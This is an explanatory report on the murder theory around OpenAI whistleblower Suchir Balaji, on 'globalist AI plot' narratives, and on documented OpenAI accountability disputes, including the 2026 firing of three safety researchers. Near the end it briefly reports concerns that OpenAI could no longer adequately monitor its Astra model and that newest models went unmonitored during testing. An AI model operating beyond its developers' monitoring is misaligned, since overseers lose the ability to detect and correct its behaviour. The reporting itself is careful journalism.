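Musk's following was about 16 times the number of American adults who regularly get news from Carlson's network, but many of his followers live abroad or rarely open the site, and people who don't follow him see his posts too. Follower counts therefore can't show how many Americans came across the claim, let alone how many believed it.

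Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, became involved through Carlson. Ramarao complained during the interview that Khanna had not answered her letters, and Carlson texted him while they were recording. On January 15 Khanna replied to a post on X in which Ramarao had tagged Musk and Kash Patel, Trump's nominee to lead the FBI. He cited her "very serious concerns about foul play" and called for a "full and transparent investigation" by the FBI "or appropriate agency" (American Kahani, *Congressman Ro Khanna Wants FBI to Do Full and Transparent Investigation*, 2025).

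Khanna attributed the suspicion to the family and did not endorse the murder claim. In a statement quoted in KTVU's *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower want outside investigation of their son's death*, he said only that he trusted federal agencies to investigate. Ramarao told the station she wanted an inquiry "rather than speculating about something". But a congressman's use of the words "foul play" gave the story a standing that a podcast could not, and let people present the suspicion as bipartisan.

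His request was reasonable at the time because outsiders had almost nothing to check. The medical examiner had issued only a preliminary ruling, and the full report was still a month away. The family declined to show reporters the private autopsy. Nolan Higdon, a lecturer at California State University, East Bay, who studies propaganda, told the newspaper that the affair was "a fascinating baseless conspiracy". That was a fair description of the charge against OpenAI, but it was premature to apply it to people who only doubted a ruling whose grounds the city had not yet published.

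Subramaniam Vincent, an ethics expert at Santa Clara University, said the "kernel of truth" in the story was what Balaji had been doing in the month before he died. Balaji really was in a dispute with OpenAI, so even people who knew nothing about the apartment could easily imagine a motive.

### After the official report

The claim did not fade after the city published its findings, which suggests that a lack of information was not the main thing sustaining it. NewsNation, a cable channel outside the populist right, broadcast an exclusive interview with the parents after the police chief had sent them his letter. They said that professionals had killed their son because he was about to reveal "something illegal" in the AI industry. The channel also reported the chief's conclusions.

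The interview's one new piece of evidence was Ramarao's statement that her son had written in his journal, "I'm a credible threat because of New York Times." The quotation, if accurate, shows that he thought his evidence could hurt OpenAI, but not that anyone had threatened him. The family's lawyer, Kevin Rooney, was more careful than his clients. He did not believe Balaji had killed himself, but he conceded that it was "not impossible" for a person to fire a shot at that angle.

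### Carlson questions Altman

Carlson brought the claim back to a large audience on September 10, 2025, when he released an interview with Altman. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript* (2025), he first asked whether OpenAI had ever taken copyrighted material without paying for it. Altman replied that the company trained on publicly available information and was strict about what ChatGPT would reproduce. That did not answer the question about payment, and asking again might have produced something useful. Carlson instead brought up a programmer who had accused the company of stealing "and then he wound up murdered", and asked, "What was that?" The conversation moved away from the documented concern about copyright, and Altman spent the next several minutes on the murder claim, where the evidence favoured him.

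Altman called the death a great tragedy and said Balaji had committed suicide. When pressed for his reasons, he said he had read the whole medical record and that Balaji had bought the gun himself. He asked Carlson whether it didn't look like suicide to him too. "No, he was definitely murdered," Carlson said, citing signs of a struggle, cut camera wires, blood in multiple rooms, a takeaway order and the absence of a note.

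Some of these details had become exaggerated before they reached Carlson. Gizmodo's *Tucker Carlson and Sam Altman Get Dark* connects the cut wires to a photograph that Ramarao posted on X, which she said showed wires in the building's elevator. Carlson stated as fact that the wires belonged to "the surveillance camera". The claim about blood in several rooms also fits poorly with the police body-camera footage.

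Carlson stated the murder as his own conclusion but attributed the accusation against Altman to Ramarao. "And his mother claims he was murdered on your orders," he said. Altman asked whether Carlson believed that. Carlson said he was asking, then said it was "worth looking into". Altman started to say he hadn't done many interviews where someone accused him of that, and Carlson cut in: "I'm not accusing you at all. I'm just saying his mother says that." When Altman said it sounded like an accusation, Carlson replied "Of course" and denied it again.

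Carlson's denial was literally true, and the difference between making an accusation and reporting one can matter in defamation law. But he had just told his audience that somebody had certainly killed one of OpenAI's critics, and he had named only one suspect. Few viewers will have given his disclaimer as much weight as these claims. Because Carlson quoted Balaji's mother, Altman also could not reject the charge without contradicting a grieving parent. When Altman said that Balaji's memory and family deserved more respect, Carlson answered that he was asking "at the behest of his family".

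It is also uncertain whether Ramarao had accused Altman of ordering a killing. On Carlson's programme eight months earlier, she had said that she did not know whether Altman was involved. She may have gone further elsewhere in the meantime. In an interview published the week after the Altman episode, she defined justice as a homicide ruling, accountability for everyone involved, victory for the Times in its lawsuit and the loss of Altman's position. Those demands clearly show that she blamed him for something, but not that she believed he had ordered a killing.

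Altman's best answer was to admit that the death had sounded "very suspicious" to him at first. He said he changed his mind after a second report, which described the bullet's path and the likely sequence of events in the room. Carlson took Altman's initial suspicion as proof that he was "not being crazy". When Altman asked why the same report had not changed Carlson's mind, Carlson said that it "just didn't make any sense" to him and returned to the wires, the blood and the wig.

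Altman never mentioned the deadbolt, the key-fob records or the footage, which are the strongest evidence that Balaji was alone. He did reply that many people who take their own lives leave no note, and that people do order food beforehand. But Carlson mostly offered concrete details, while Altman mostly referred to documents that few viewers had read and objected to the tone. Because Altman headed the company under suspicion, his word would also count least with a doubtful audience. He said Ramarao had declined his offer to speak with her, which matches what she told Carlson in January.

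Carlson also claimed that San Francisco had "refused to investigate it beyond just calling it a suicide". Gizmodo pointed out that he was wrong. The city had published its findings seven months earlier, and Carlson told Altman that he had looked at them. He also complained that he had alerted Khanna and "nothing ever happened", but did not mention Khanna's public call for an investigation.

### Musk's stake in the story

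Hours after the interview appeared, Musk posted "He was murdered", according to *Elon Musk escalates feud with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory* (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2025). In December he had written only that the death didn't seem like a suicide. He became more certain while the public evidence for suicide grew much stronger.

Musk had a lot to gain from suspicion of OpenAI. He left the company in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. In March 2024 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its original mission. He dropped the case in June and revived it in August. In August 2025, the month before the Altman interview, X and xAI sued OpenAI and Apple, alleging that they had worked together to hold back Musk's AI business. Altman told Carlson that Musk was trying to "slow us down". Musk may have believed what he posted, and his rivalry with OpenAI doesn't make the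 claim false, but his endorsement is no substitute for evidence. His three-word post did not mention the lawsuits.

Musk's X posts about the dispute became an issue when his lawsuit over OpenAI's mission went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. He had just posted that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "stole a charity". Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told him to control his "propensity to use social media to make things worse outside this courtroom". In May an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case was about OpenAI's conduct as a charity, so the outcome has no bearing on how Balaji died.

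### Beyond the American right

Indian news outlets followed the story closely from the beginning. Balaji's parents had immigrated from India, and his career was the kind that many Indian families hope for. Some retellings of the January interview made its accusations stronger. Ramarao told Carlson that her son had documents "against OpenAI", described his return from Catalina Island, and then said "They have attacked him and killed him." The American Bazaar joined the first and last of these statements into one quotation, so "they" seems to mean OpenAI.

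Something similar happened with the papers that the Times thought Balaji might hold. Carlson said they "implicated OpenAI in crime", although the Times was bringing a civil suit. Ramarao agreed, though she admitted that she did not know what the papers were. ThePrint then attributed the phrase to her in the headline *Suchir Balaji had ‘documents implicating OpenAI, lost his life for a cause’*. Russia's state broadcaster, RT, also covered the interview, in *OpenAI whistleblower’s mother disputes his ‘suicide’*.

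In the United States, writers adapted the story to their own politics. For Carlson, it was about corrupt California and a godless technology elite. The left-leaning site AlterNet introduced Altman as "the new pal of President Donald Trump" in *Death of whistleblower tied to Trump associate raises concerns about foul play*. In April 2026, Silverman asked in The Nation, a left-wing magazine, whether exposing OpenAI had cost Balaji his life, a question that fits either murder or suicide. Even hostile coverage of Carlson spread the accusation. The Daily Beast's *Tucker Carlson Asks CEO If He Ordered Employee's Murder* treats it as a conspiracy theory and gives the official findings, but people who saw only the headline learned of the accusation without the evidence against it. Outlook Business' *Tucker Carlson Presses Sam Altman over OpenAI Whistleblower Death* handled this better by putting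 the findings in the summary at the top.

Ramarao's account also changed. In January 2025 she told Carlson that her son never spoke up while he worked at OpenAI, because he expected management to disapprove. In *My son was murdered after whistleblowing on OpenAI* (The Spectator, September 2025), Mac Ghlionn reports her as saying that the company sidelined him after he raised concerns about its methods. She may have learned more by then, or Mac Ghlionn may have misunderstood her. The difference matters because retaliation inside the company would be a documented concern if records or colleagues confirmed it. The article also describes her plans to attend a congressional briefing on September 17 in support of better legal protection for whistleblowers, a cause that doesn't depend on how her son died.

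Ramarao and experts her family had hired made most of the argument that the death was a murder, from the first post on X to The Spectator's coverage. Someone who saw the claim on a podcast, a cable channel and an Indian news site could easily have thought several newsrooms had confirmed it, when each had mainly interviewed or quoted Ramarao.

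## What do people mean when they call AI a globalist plot?

People who call AI a globalist plot claim that a small international elite is building or steering the technology to gain control over ordinary people, and is hiding this behind promises of cures, convenience or safety. They disagree about who belongs to the elite and what it wants. Most start from something true, such as a company's lobbying or a billionaire's public remark, and add a hidden purpose for which they have no evidence.

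### The word "globalist"

In the neutral sense of the word, a globalist is someone who thinks about economic and foreign policy in worldwide terms. But the American Jewish Committee lists the word in its glossary of antisemitic language. People have long used it to claim that Jews are loyal to a worldwide order instead of their own countries, and that this order gives them control of banks, governments and the press. Hitler called Jews "international elements" who did business everywhere, and contrasted them with people bound to the soil of their fatherland. Salon (2018) connects the theme with *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery published in Russia in 1903 and presented as a record of a Jewish plan to rule the world.

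American anti-communists told a similar story, often without mentioning Jews. The John Birch Society, founded in 1958, taught that communist sympathizers were using international agreements to weaken the United States.

The word "globalist" was uncommon until Donald Trump's first campaign. In April 2016 Trump promised not to surrender the country to "the false song of globalism", and his followers began using "globalist" as a slur, according to History News Network's *Globalism Doesn’t Mean What Donald Trump Thinks It Means*. The word appeared 306 times in English-language newspapers in 2000 and in more than 6,000 articles in 2018. In March 2018 Trump said of his departing economic adviser, Gary Cohn, "He may be a globalist, but I still like him." The Daily Beast (2018) noted that Bannon, Breitbart and Infowars had repeatedly used the word against Cohn and Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner,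 who are both Jewish. But Cohn had just resigned over Trump's tariffs, so Trump may have meant only Cohn's views on trade.

It is therefore hard to judge a speaker's intent from the word alone. AJC gives one fairly clear example, a post calling the journalist Jake Tapper "half globalist", which makes sense only as a remark about his ancestry. Someone who calls a supporter of free trade a globalist is usually complaining about a policy, but someone who means a hidden group that controls governments and banks is much closer to the old myth, even if they don't name any Jews or know the idea's origin. Stories about an AI plot usually involve such a group, and several of the executives in them, including Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, are Jewish.

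### From the Great Reset to AI

Many of the AI stories borrow from an older one about the World Economic Forum (WEF), best known for its yearly meeting of politicians and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. In June 2020 the WEF launched the "Great Reset", a call for governments to use the recovery from the pandemic to make markets fairer and put technology to better social use. In *The 'Great Reset'*, an explainer published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in March 2023, Gallagher and O'Connor point out that the initiative contained no specific programmes, so people could read into it whatever they liked. Within four days of the launch, someone had posted a video calling it a "New World Order power grab". By November, Carlson, Beck and Breitbart were describing it in similar terms.

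According to the Great Reset conspiracy theory, WEF founder Klaus Schwab and his allies orchestrated the lockdowns, or even the pandemic. Their supposed goal is economic collapse, socialist rule or a corporate surveillance state, depending on who is telling the story. Naomi Klein, writing in The Intercept (2020), called the theory a "conspiracy smoothie" because people on the far right and the far left had mixed in whatever they already feared. Fox News mentioned the phrase "Great Reset" more than 60 times in 2022, up from about 20 in 2020, according to a count cited by Fortune (2023), though that is still only about once a week across the whole channel.

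People who believe in the plot mostly rely on public statements by its supposed members. *Great Reset and Boundaries of Conspiracy Theory* (Christensen and Au, 2023) describes how people online took it as proof that Justin Trudeau belonged to the conspiracy when he used the WEF's language in a speech as Canada's prime minister. The slogan "You'll own nothing. And you'll be happy" comes from WEF promotional material. It summed up a future imagined by the Danish politician Ida Auken, who later explained that this future was not her idea of a utopia. Gallagher and O'Connor still see valid reasons to watch what the WEF does, and call it an influential lobbying organisation.

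AI entered the story partly through the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. Mind Matters' *A Great Reset Historian Muses on What To Do With “Useless” People* (2022) introduced him as a key adviser to the WEF. A year later, social media users claimed that the WEF wanted AI to write new holy texts. PolitiFact traced the claim to an interview in which Harari talked about AI, and found that he held no leadership position at the WEF and was not speaking at one of its events. In August 2023, Kulkarni fact-checked a clip that people were sharing as evidence of a plan to control the population (*Yuval Noah Harari’s video on AI falsely linked to a conspiracy theory*, 2023). The clip came from a speech in which Harari warned about the dangers of AI. Anyone who warns about AI in public is easy to misrepresent this way, because a short clip of a warning can sound like a threat.

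Beck and Justin Haskins connected AI to the Great Reset in their book *Dark Future*, published in July 2023. Haskins told Roth in an interview, *The next phase of the Great Reset may bring a ‘Dark Future’*, that elites in Davos want developers to build AI around "environmental, social, and governance" scores, which investors use to rate companies on matters such as pollution and diversity. He said banks could then use AI to decide who gets credit according to the elites' favourite causes, and people would become easier to control.

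Roth asked Haskins what the elites were after. Haskins listed money, fear, a saviour complex and the desire for power, and said he didn't think there was "one unifying motivation". Mixed motives are more believable than a single mastermind, but they weaken the case for a plot. Bankers, officials and executives who each want more influence will often support the same policies without having agreed on anything. Haskins did claim that the elites share "a common understanding of what must be done", but the evidence he described was their own published proposals. These show what some influential people favour, but don't show that anyone is directing them.

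### Bannon and the takeover by technology executives

The villains in Bannon's version are American technology executives who, he believes, have taken over the government from inside Trump's coalition, and the story has little to do with Davos. "We've turned the nation over to them," he told The New York Times in early 2025, in an interview quoted in New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism*. He warned that Musk's ideas would take the country back to feudalism. Salon reported in June 2025 that he was telling *War Room* listeners that Musk, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were pursuing AI for eternal life and for "money and power". After a conservative conference in December, he reduced the issue to one question, "Who controls the country?", in an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*.

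A left-wing critic of corporate power could say much of this, and the alliance between the executives and the government is well documented. Musk led a White House task force on cutting government. Altman stood beside Trump in January 2025 to announce a huge investment in data centers. That spring, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) recounts that Trump tried to impose the same rule by executive order in December 2025, and that his March 2026 plans again included overriding state laws.

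Bannon goes beyond this record when he attributes a shared secret aim to the executives. In an undated talk transcribed by Media Matters, he dismissed promises that new technology would save children as "all crap" and said that "they", whom he did not name, were trying to replace homo sapiens. Some technologists talk openly about extending life or merging with machines, but that doesn't show that the industry as a whole shares the goal, or that its medical work is a cover for it.

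The people Bannon lists are also unlikely allies. Musk has sued Altman's company, and Amodei left it to build a competitor. *Silicon Rebellion* notes that critics on both the left and the right tend to ignore such feuds when they group these men together as "tech oligarchs". Even Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a ban on superintelligence, told Dispatches that anyone who believes AI company employees just want power or money should go to some parties with them. In his experience, they sincerely expect to build something that could transform the economy or cause human extinction, and they struggle with that.

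### Basic income as the hidden goal

In his March 2026 book *Code Red*, Wynton Hall of Breitbart treats fear of losing jobs to AI as a pretext for redistributing wealth and introducing universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone.

Altman supports basic income. He helped pay for a study that gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed taxing large companies and land and giving the proceeds to every adult. He also co-founded Worldcoin, which offers digital currency to people who let a device scan their irises. Its executives have presented it as a way to provide a basic income to people who lose work to AI, according to Derrick Broze, writing for the website The Last American Vagabond in January 2025. AI companies also keep predicting mass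 unemployment. Amodei has said that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent.

It is fair to ask whether people who make such predictions have something to gain. *Silicon Rebellion* offers a simpler motive than redistribution. When Amodei says AI can replace most workers, he is also telling investors that the market for his product is as large as the world's payroll. That message can make him money even if there is never a basic income, and the taxes Altman proposes would fall on companies like his and Amodei's.

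Altman's advocacy hasn't been secret either. He published the essay under his own name. The study he helped fund, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), reported that people who received the larger payments worked a little over an hour less per week than those who received $50. Critics of basic income could use that finding, so a deceptive campaign would have had good reason to bury it.

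A pretext can also rest on a real problem. Haskins told Roth that AI and other technologies could displace hundreds of millions of jobs, so he and Beck don't think the danger is invented. If many people do lose their jobs, supporters of basic income will argue that they were right. Opponents don't need to allege a plot to argue that the policy is too expensive or discourages work. To show that the warnings are a trick, they would need evidence that the people giving them privately believe something else or agreed with one another to exaggerate.

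### Stargate and the cancer vaccine

Trump announced Stargate on January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration. Nover's *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* describes it as a privately funded joint venture to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. Much of the anger about it came from a few sentences by Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, a software company backing the venture. He said AI could help detect a cancer early, analyse the tumour's genes and design an mRNA vaccine for that one patient in about 48 hours. mRNA vaccines, which include the best-known COVID-19 vaccines, give cells temporary instructions for making a protein, which the immune system then learns to attack.

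Western Standard's *MAGA nation pushes back on digital ID, mRNA vaccines* quotes one Trump supporter who wrote that the president would lose his base by backing more mRNA vaccines, and another who preferred the Black Death to an mRNA shot. They distrusted the vaccines and felt betrayed by Trump, but they did not describe a plot. Some critics of the vaccines liked the rest of the Stargate project. Blaze Media's *Trump’s new mRNA vaccine* reports that Ron Simmons, a guest on a BlazeTV programme, said a 48-hour vaccine "scares me to death" and then that he was excited to see what Stargate would produce.

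Ellison was describing a real field of research, though a vaccine in 48 hours was still a hope. KFF Health News' *MRNA Vaccines, Once a Trump Boast, Now Face Attacks* reported that scores of trials of mRNA cancer vaccines were under way in early 2025, and that some vaccines had cut the risk of death and recurrence by about half for certain patients. But his audience had become more suspicious. Reviews of deaths have not found that COVID-19 vaccines killed more people than the virus, yet in a KFF poll published in January 2025, four in ten Republicans thought this was probably or definitely true, up from a quarter in 2023.

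In one article, Broze turned the announcement into a much larger story by connecting the vaccine remark with Oracle's early work for the CIA, Worldcoin's iris scans and Altman's attendance at the 2023 Bilderberg meeting, a private conference of politicians and executives. He also brought up Balaji's death. Broze conceded that there was no evidence that Altman or anyone else at OpenAI was involved in "the coverup", but that wording assumes there was one. He added that the company's leaders might have wanted to suppress damaging information. Most of the individual facts in the article are easy to check, and Broze linked them by calling everyone involved a "technocrat".

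Broze did the same with evidence against the theory. Musk publicly mocked Stargate's backers for not having the money, which conspirators would be unlikely to do. Broze answered that Musk and Altman were both still funding technologies that could lead to a "Technocratic State". By that reasoning, a quarrel between two members of the group can never count against the theory. Broze did not support Trump's movement, which he called a home for Big Tech's fake populists, so the story appeals to people outside the populist right too.

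Beck's 2025 article *Stargate's dark truth* linked the project to the WEF through MGX, an investment firm founded by the government of the United Arab Emirates. MGX is one of Stargate's backers, and Americans may reasonably want to know what a foreign government gets for its money. But Beck's only link between MGX and the WEF is his statement that the Emirati government is "deeply aligned" with it. Many governments work with the WEF, and Trump addressed the Davos meeting by video two days after announcing Stargate. Beck also blamed "globalist corporations" that had pushed lockdowns and insect-based diets, but didn't say which of Stargate's backers had done so.

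Beck's article also misquotes Ellison, who told investors in 2024 that constant recording meant citizens "will be on their best behavior". The article says they "will have to be". The original was alarming enough, but the added words make Ellison's prediction sound like an order.

### Central control and open models

People who build AI have their own version of the story, in which the largest companies want to keep the technology to themselves. *Silicon Rebellion*, written by the co-founder of an AI start-up, accuses Google, Anthropic and OpenAI of competing for regulatory capture. According to the essay, they warn the public about powerful AI in the wrong hands and then argue that only they can be trusted with it. The co-founder's side wants open models, which anyone can download, change and run on their own machines. Both the charge and the companies' replies come from people with a commercial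 and political interest in the outcome.

There is some evidence for it. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to regulate AI and suggested licences for the most capable models. A large company can afford to get a licence far more easily than a start-up can, and developers who give their models away might not be able to meet the conditions.

But the same companies have also worked against regulation. Bourgon complained to Dispatches that their chief executives talk about danger while their lobbyists in Washington do something else, and that some of them fund political committees to defeat candidates who take the risk of extinction seriously. Self-interest can explain both the support for regulation and the opposition to it, without a secret agreement. A company may welcome one mild federal law, especially one that burdens its competitors, and still fight dozens of stricter state laws. The big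 developers also compete so hard that a secret agreement is unlikely unless there is direct evidence of one.

Concern about open models can also be sincere. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it if it proves dangerous. Some populists and investors go further and say the safety advocates who make this argument are part of the plot.

### How lobbying differs from a secret plot

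Lobbyists try to influence public decisions, and much of their work happens in the open. For example, in March 2025 OpenAI published a proposal asking the White House to relieve AI developers of state regulation. Federal law requires lobbyists to register and report their clients, the issues they work on and roughly how much they are paid. Political committees that spend money on elections have to list their donors.

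These rules leave large gaps. Reports don't record what a lobbyist said in a meeting, and some nonprofit groups can spend money on politics without naming their donors. A company may also give the public one reason for a policy and officials another. If several companies secretly agree to deceive the public, their lobbying has become a conspiracy in the ordinary sense, as it did with the cigarette makers. The case against the cigarette makers rested largely on their internal documents, and nobody who alleges a globalist AI plot has produced comparable evidence of such an agreement.

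The stories also assume an unusual degree of control. Robinson and Watson (2025) studied how Canadian protesters and their supporters blamed pandemic rules on the WEF in *Conspiracy theory, anti-globalism, and the Freedom Convoy*. They use "personification" to mean explaining the work of many institutions by the intentions of a few powerful people, who supposedly control nearly everything and intend all of it. In Canada, this hid the fact that provincial governments had made many of the rules and that officials had made mistakes.

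The failed ban on state AI laws shows why "globalist plot" is a poor description of the AI industry's power. The ban's supporters had the backing of the House and the president but lost 99 to 1 in the Senate, after state officials and members of both parties objected. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene turned against the measure only after voting for it in the House. Companies with that much access are powerful enough to worry about, but they can lose, and opponents who know which vote is coming can organise against them. People have less reason to organise if they think a hidden group has already decided the result.

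### How many Americans believe in a ruling secret group?

Only a minority of Americans believe in a secret elite, but the size of that minority depends on the question. In June 2020 the Pew Research Center asked about the theory that powerful people had intentionally planned the pandemic. In March 2021 PRRI, a research institute that studies religion and politics, asked about a far more extreme claim from the QAnon movement, that Satan-worshipping paedophiles control American government, media and finance. The table compares the results, in percent, with Pew figures on AI that Salon reported in June 2025.

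| View | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful people probably or definitely planned the pandemic | 25 | 34 | 18 |
| Satan-worshipping paedophiles control government, media and finance | 15 | 23 | 8 |
| Regulation of AI will not go far enough | 58 | 56 | 64 |

On the two plot questions, Republicans were roughly two to three times as likely as Democrats to agree. But most Republicans didn't agree with either claim, and a noticeable minority of Democrats did. Both surveys date from the pandemic and its aftermath, when such theories were getting a lot of attention, so today's figures may differ.

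Concern about weak regulation of AI is much more common than belief in a secret elite, and slightly higher among Democrats than Republicans. If that belief were the main reason Americans wanted stricter rules, Republicans would probably be more worried. The comparison can't settle the matter, because the data come from separate surveys and party averages are weak evidence about individuals. Some Republicans may want regulation because they believe in a plot, even if most Democrats want it for other reasons.

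*Attitudes towards AI* (2024), by Jan-Philipp Stein and colleagues, found that among 298 participants, those more inclined to believe in conspiracies tended to view AI more negatively. The sample was small, and the researchers measured a general tendency to suspect plots, not belief in any particular one. A negative view of AI is also different from support for regulating it. How many Americans believe that AI itself is a globalist project remains unknown.

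## Which accountability concerns in these stories are real?

OpenAI has put pressure on its critics, and some of the evidence comes from its own admissions. Under its contracts, departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. It sent broad subpoenas to small nonprofits, and in October 2026 it fired three safety researchers without saying exactly what they had done. None of this shows that anyone harmed Suchir Balaji, but it gives people some reason to distrust the company, which makes the murder story easier to believe.

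### Exit agreements that put staff equity at risk

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

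Sam Altman replied on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that gave the company similar powers and carried his signature. This doesn't prove that he lied, because executives do sign papers they haven't read closely, but it is a good reason not to settle a dispute about OpenAI on his word alone.

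Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. Balaji resigned about three months later, in August 2024, and criticised OpenAI under his own name. Nobody has produced an agreement under which he would have lost his shares for doing so.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal activity.

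The signatories, whose letter VentureBeat printed in full, wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risk and to tolerate open criticism from staff. They also wanted staff to have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their most contentious request was for companies not to punish someone who publishes confidential information about risks after every other way of raising them has failed. Companies have trade secrets worth protecting, as the signatories accepted, and an employee can misjudge a danger. The rule also depends on someone deciding when the other options have failed.

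OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Members of OpenAI's board led the committee, so neither measure gave staff the independent outside channel they had asked for. A group of senators later noticed that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and asked, in a letter released by Senator Schatz's office, whether the company followed such policies itself.

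The signatories disclosed very little about what they had seen. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained on the day the letter appeared that they called the company reckless but gave few details. Confidentiality agreements may explain the vagueness. They also make it hard for outsiders to tell an insider who knows something terrible from one who has only a general worry, so people guess. Balaji's case has the same problem. He published his legal argument in full, but because nobody knows what else he might have told a court, proponents of the murder story can imagine almost anything.

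### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In 2025 OpenAI demanded documents through Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's mission from several nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about a California AI safety bill, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the company had asked him for a list of every journalist and congressional office he had spoken to about its restructuring plans.

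Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking Musk's money. A party to a lawsuit may fairly ask whether its opponent is secretly paying the people who file supporting briefs. But that doesn't explain a demand for messages about a state bill, and the Midas Project hadn't taken part in the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

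OpenAI's subpoenas and their breadth are a matter of record, but its intention is harder to establish. Even if the company only wanted information, a group with a handful of staff has to spend money and time responding, and potential sources may decide not to contact it.

### The researchers fired in October 2026

News broke on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the episode.

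OpenAI said on October 9 that a "thorough investigation" had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has alleged a pattern of misconduct but has not published the details.

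The researchers describe three different conversations. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in a joint four-page letter the three also denied leaking concerns to the press about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model. They feared the company would use their dismissal to give outside auditors less access.

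Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29 with eleven sets of questions and a deadline of November 13. They asked what information the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered sharing it a firing offence. They also asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026) writes in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* that the company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

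Disappearing messages can hide a breach of policy, but many people who work on security use them routinely. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, points out that some contact with Redwood was legitimate, because OpenAI had let Redwood and METR in for six days after the break-in. Nolan also cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information at issue concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. Any company would have an ordinary reason to protect that. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Outsiders can't tell which side is right without seeing the messages.

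The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", and they were right to include "apparent". People can accurately say that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who dealt with outside evaluators and has not explained in detail why. To say that it fired them to hide a danger, they would need to show what the three had disclosed and that the company fired them because of it.

Another complaint in the same letter may matter more. The lawmakers, citing The New York Times, wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, messages or meeting notes should confirm it, and investigators would not have to guess at anyone's motives.

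OpenAI has had similar disputes before. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises the account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher fired in April 2024, who said HR formally warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal. In January 2026 the company fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. These cases make retaliation a more believable explanation for the October firings, but they can't prove it, because a large company also fires people for ordinary misconduct, and some of those people will have complained about safety.

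### What whistleblower law covers

The researchers probably have little legal protection even if their account is right. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, wrote on X that California law protects employees who report wrongdoing to the government or inside their own company. It does not protect disclosures to private groups or the press, and he thought it probably shouldn't. Nolan reached the same provisional view of this case.

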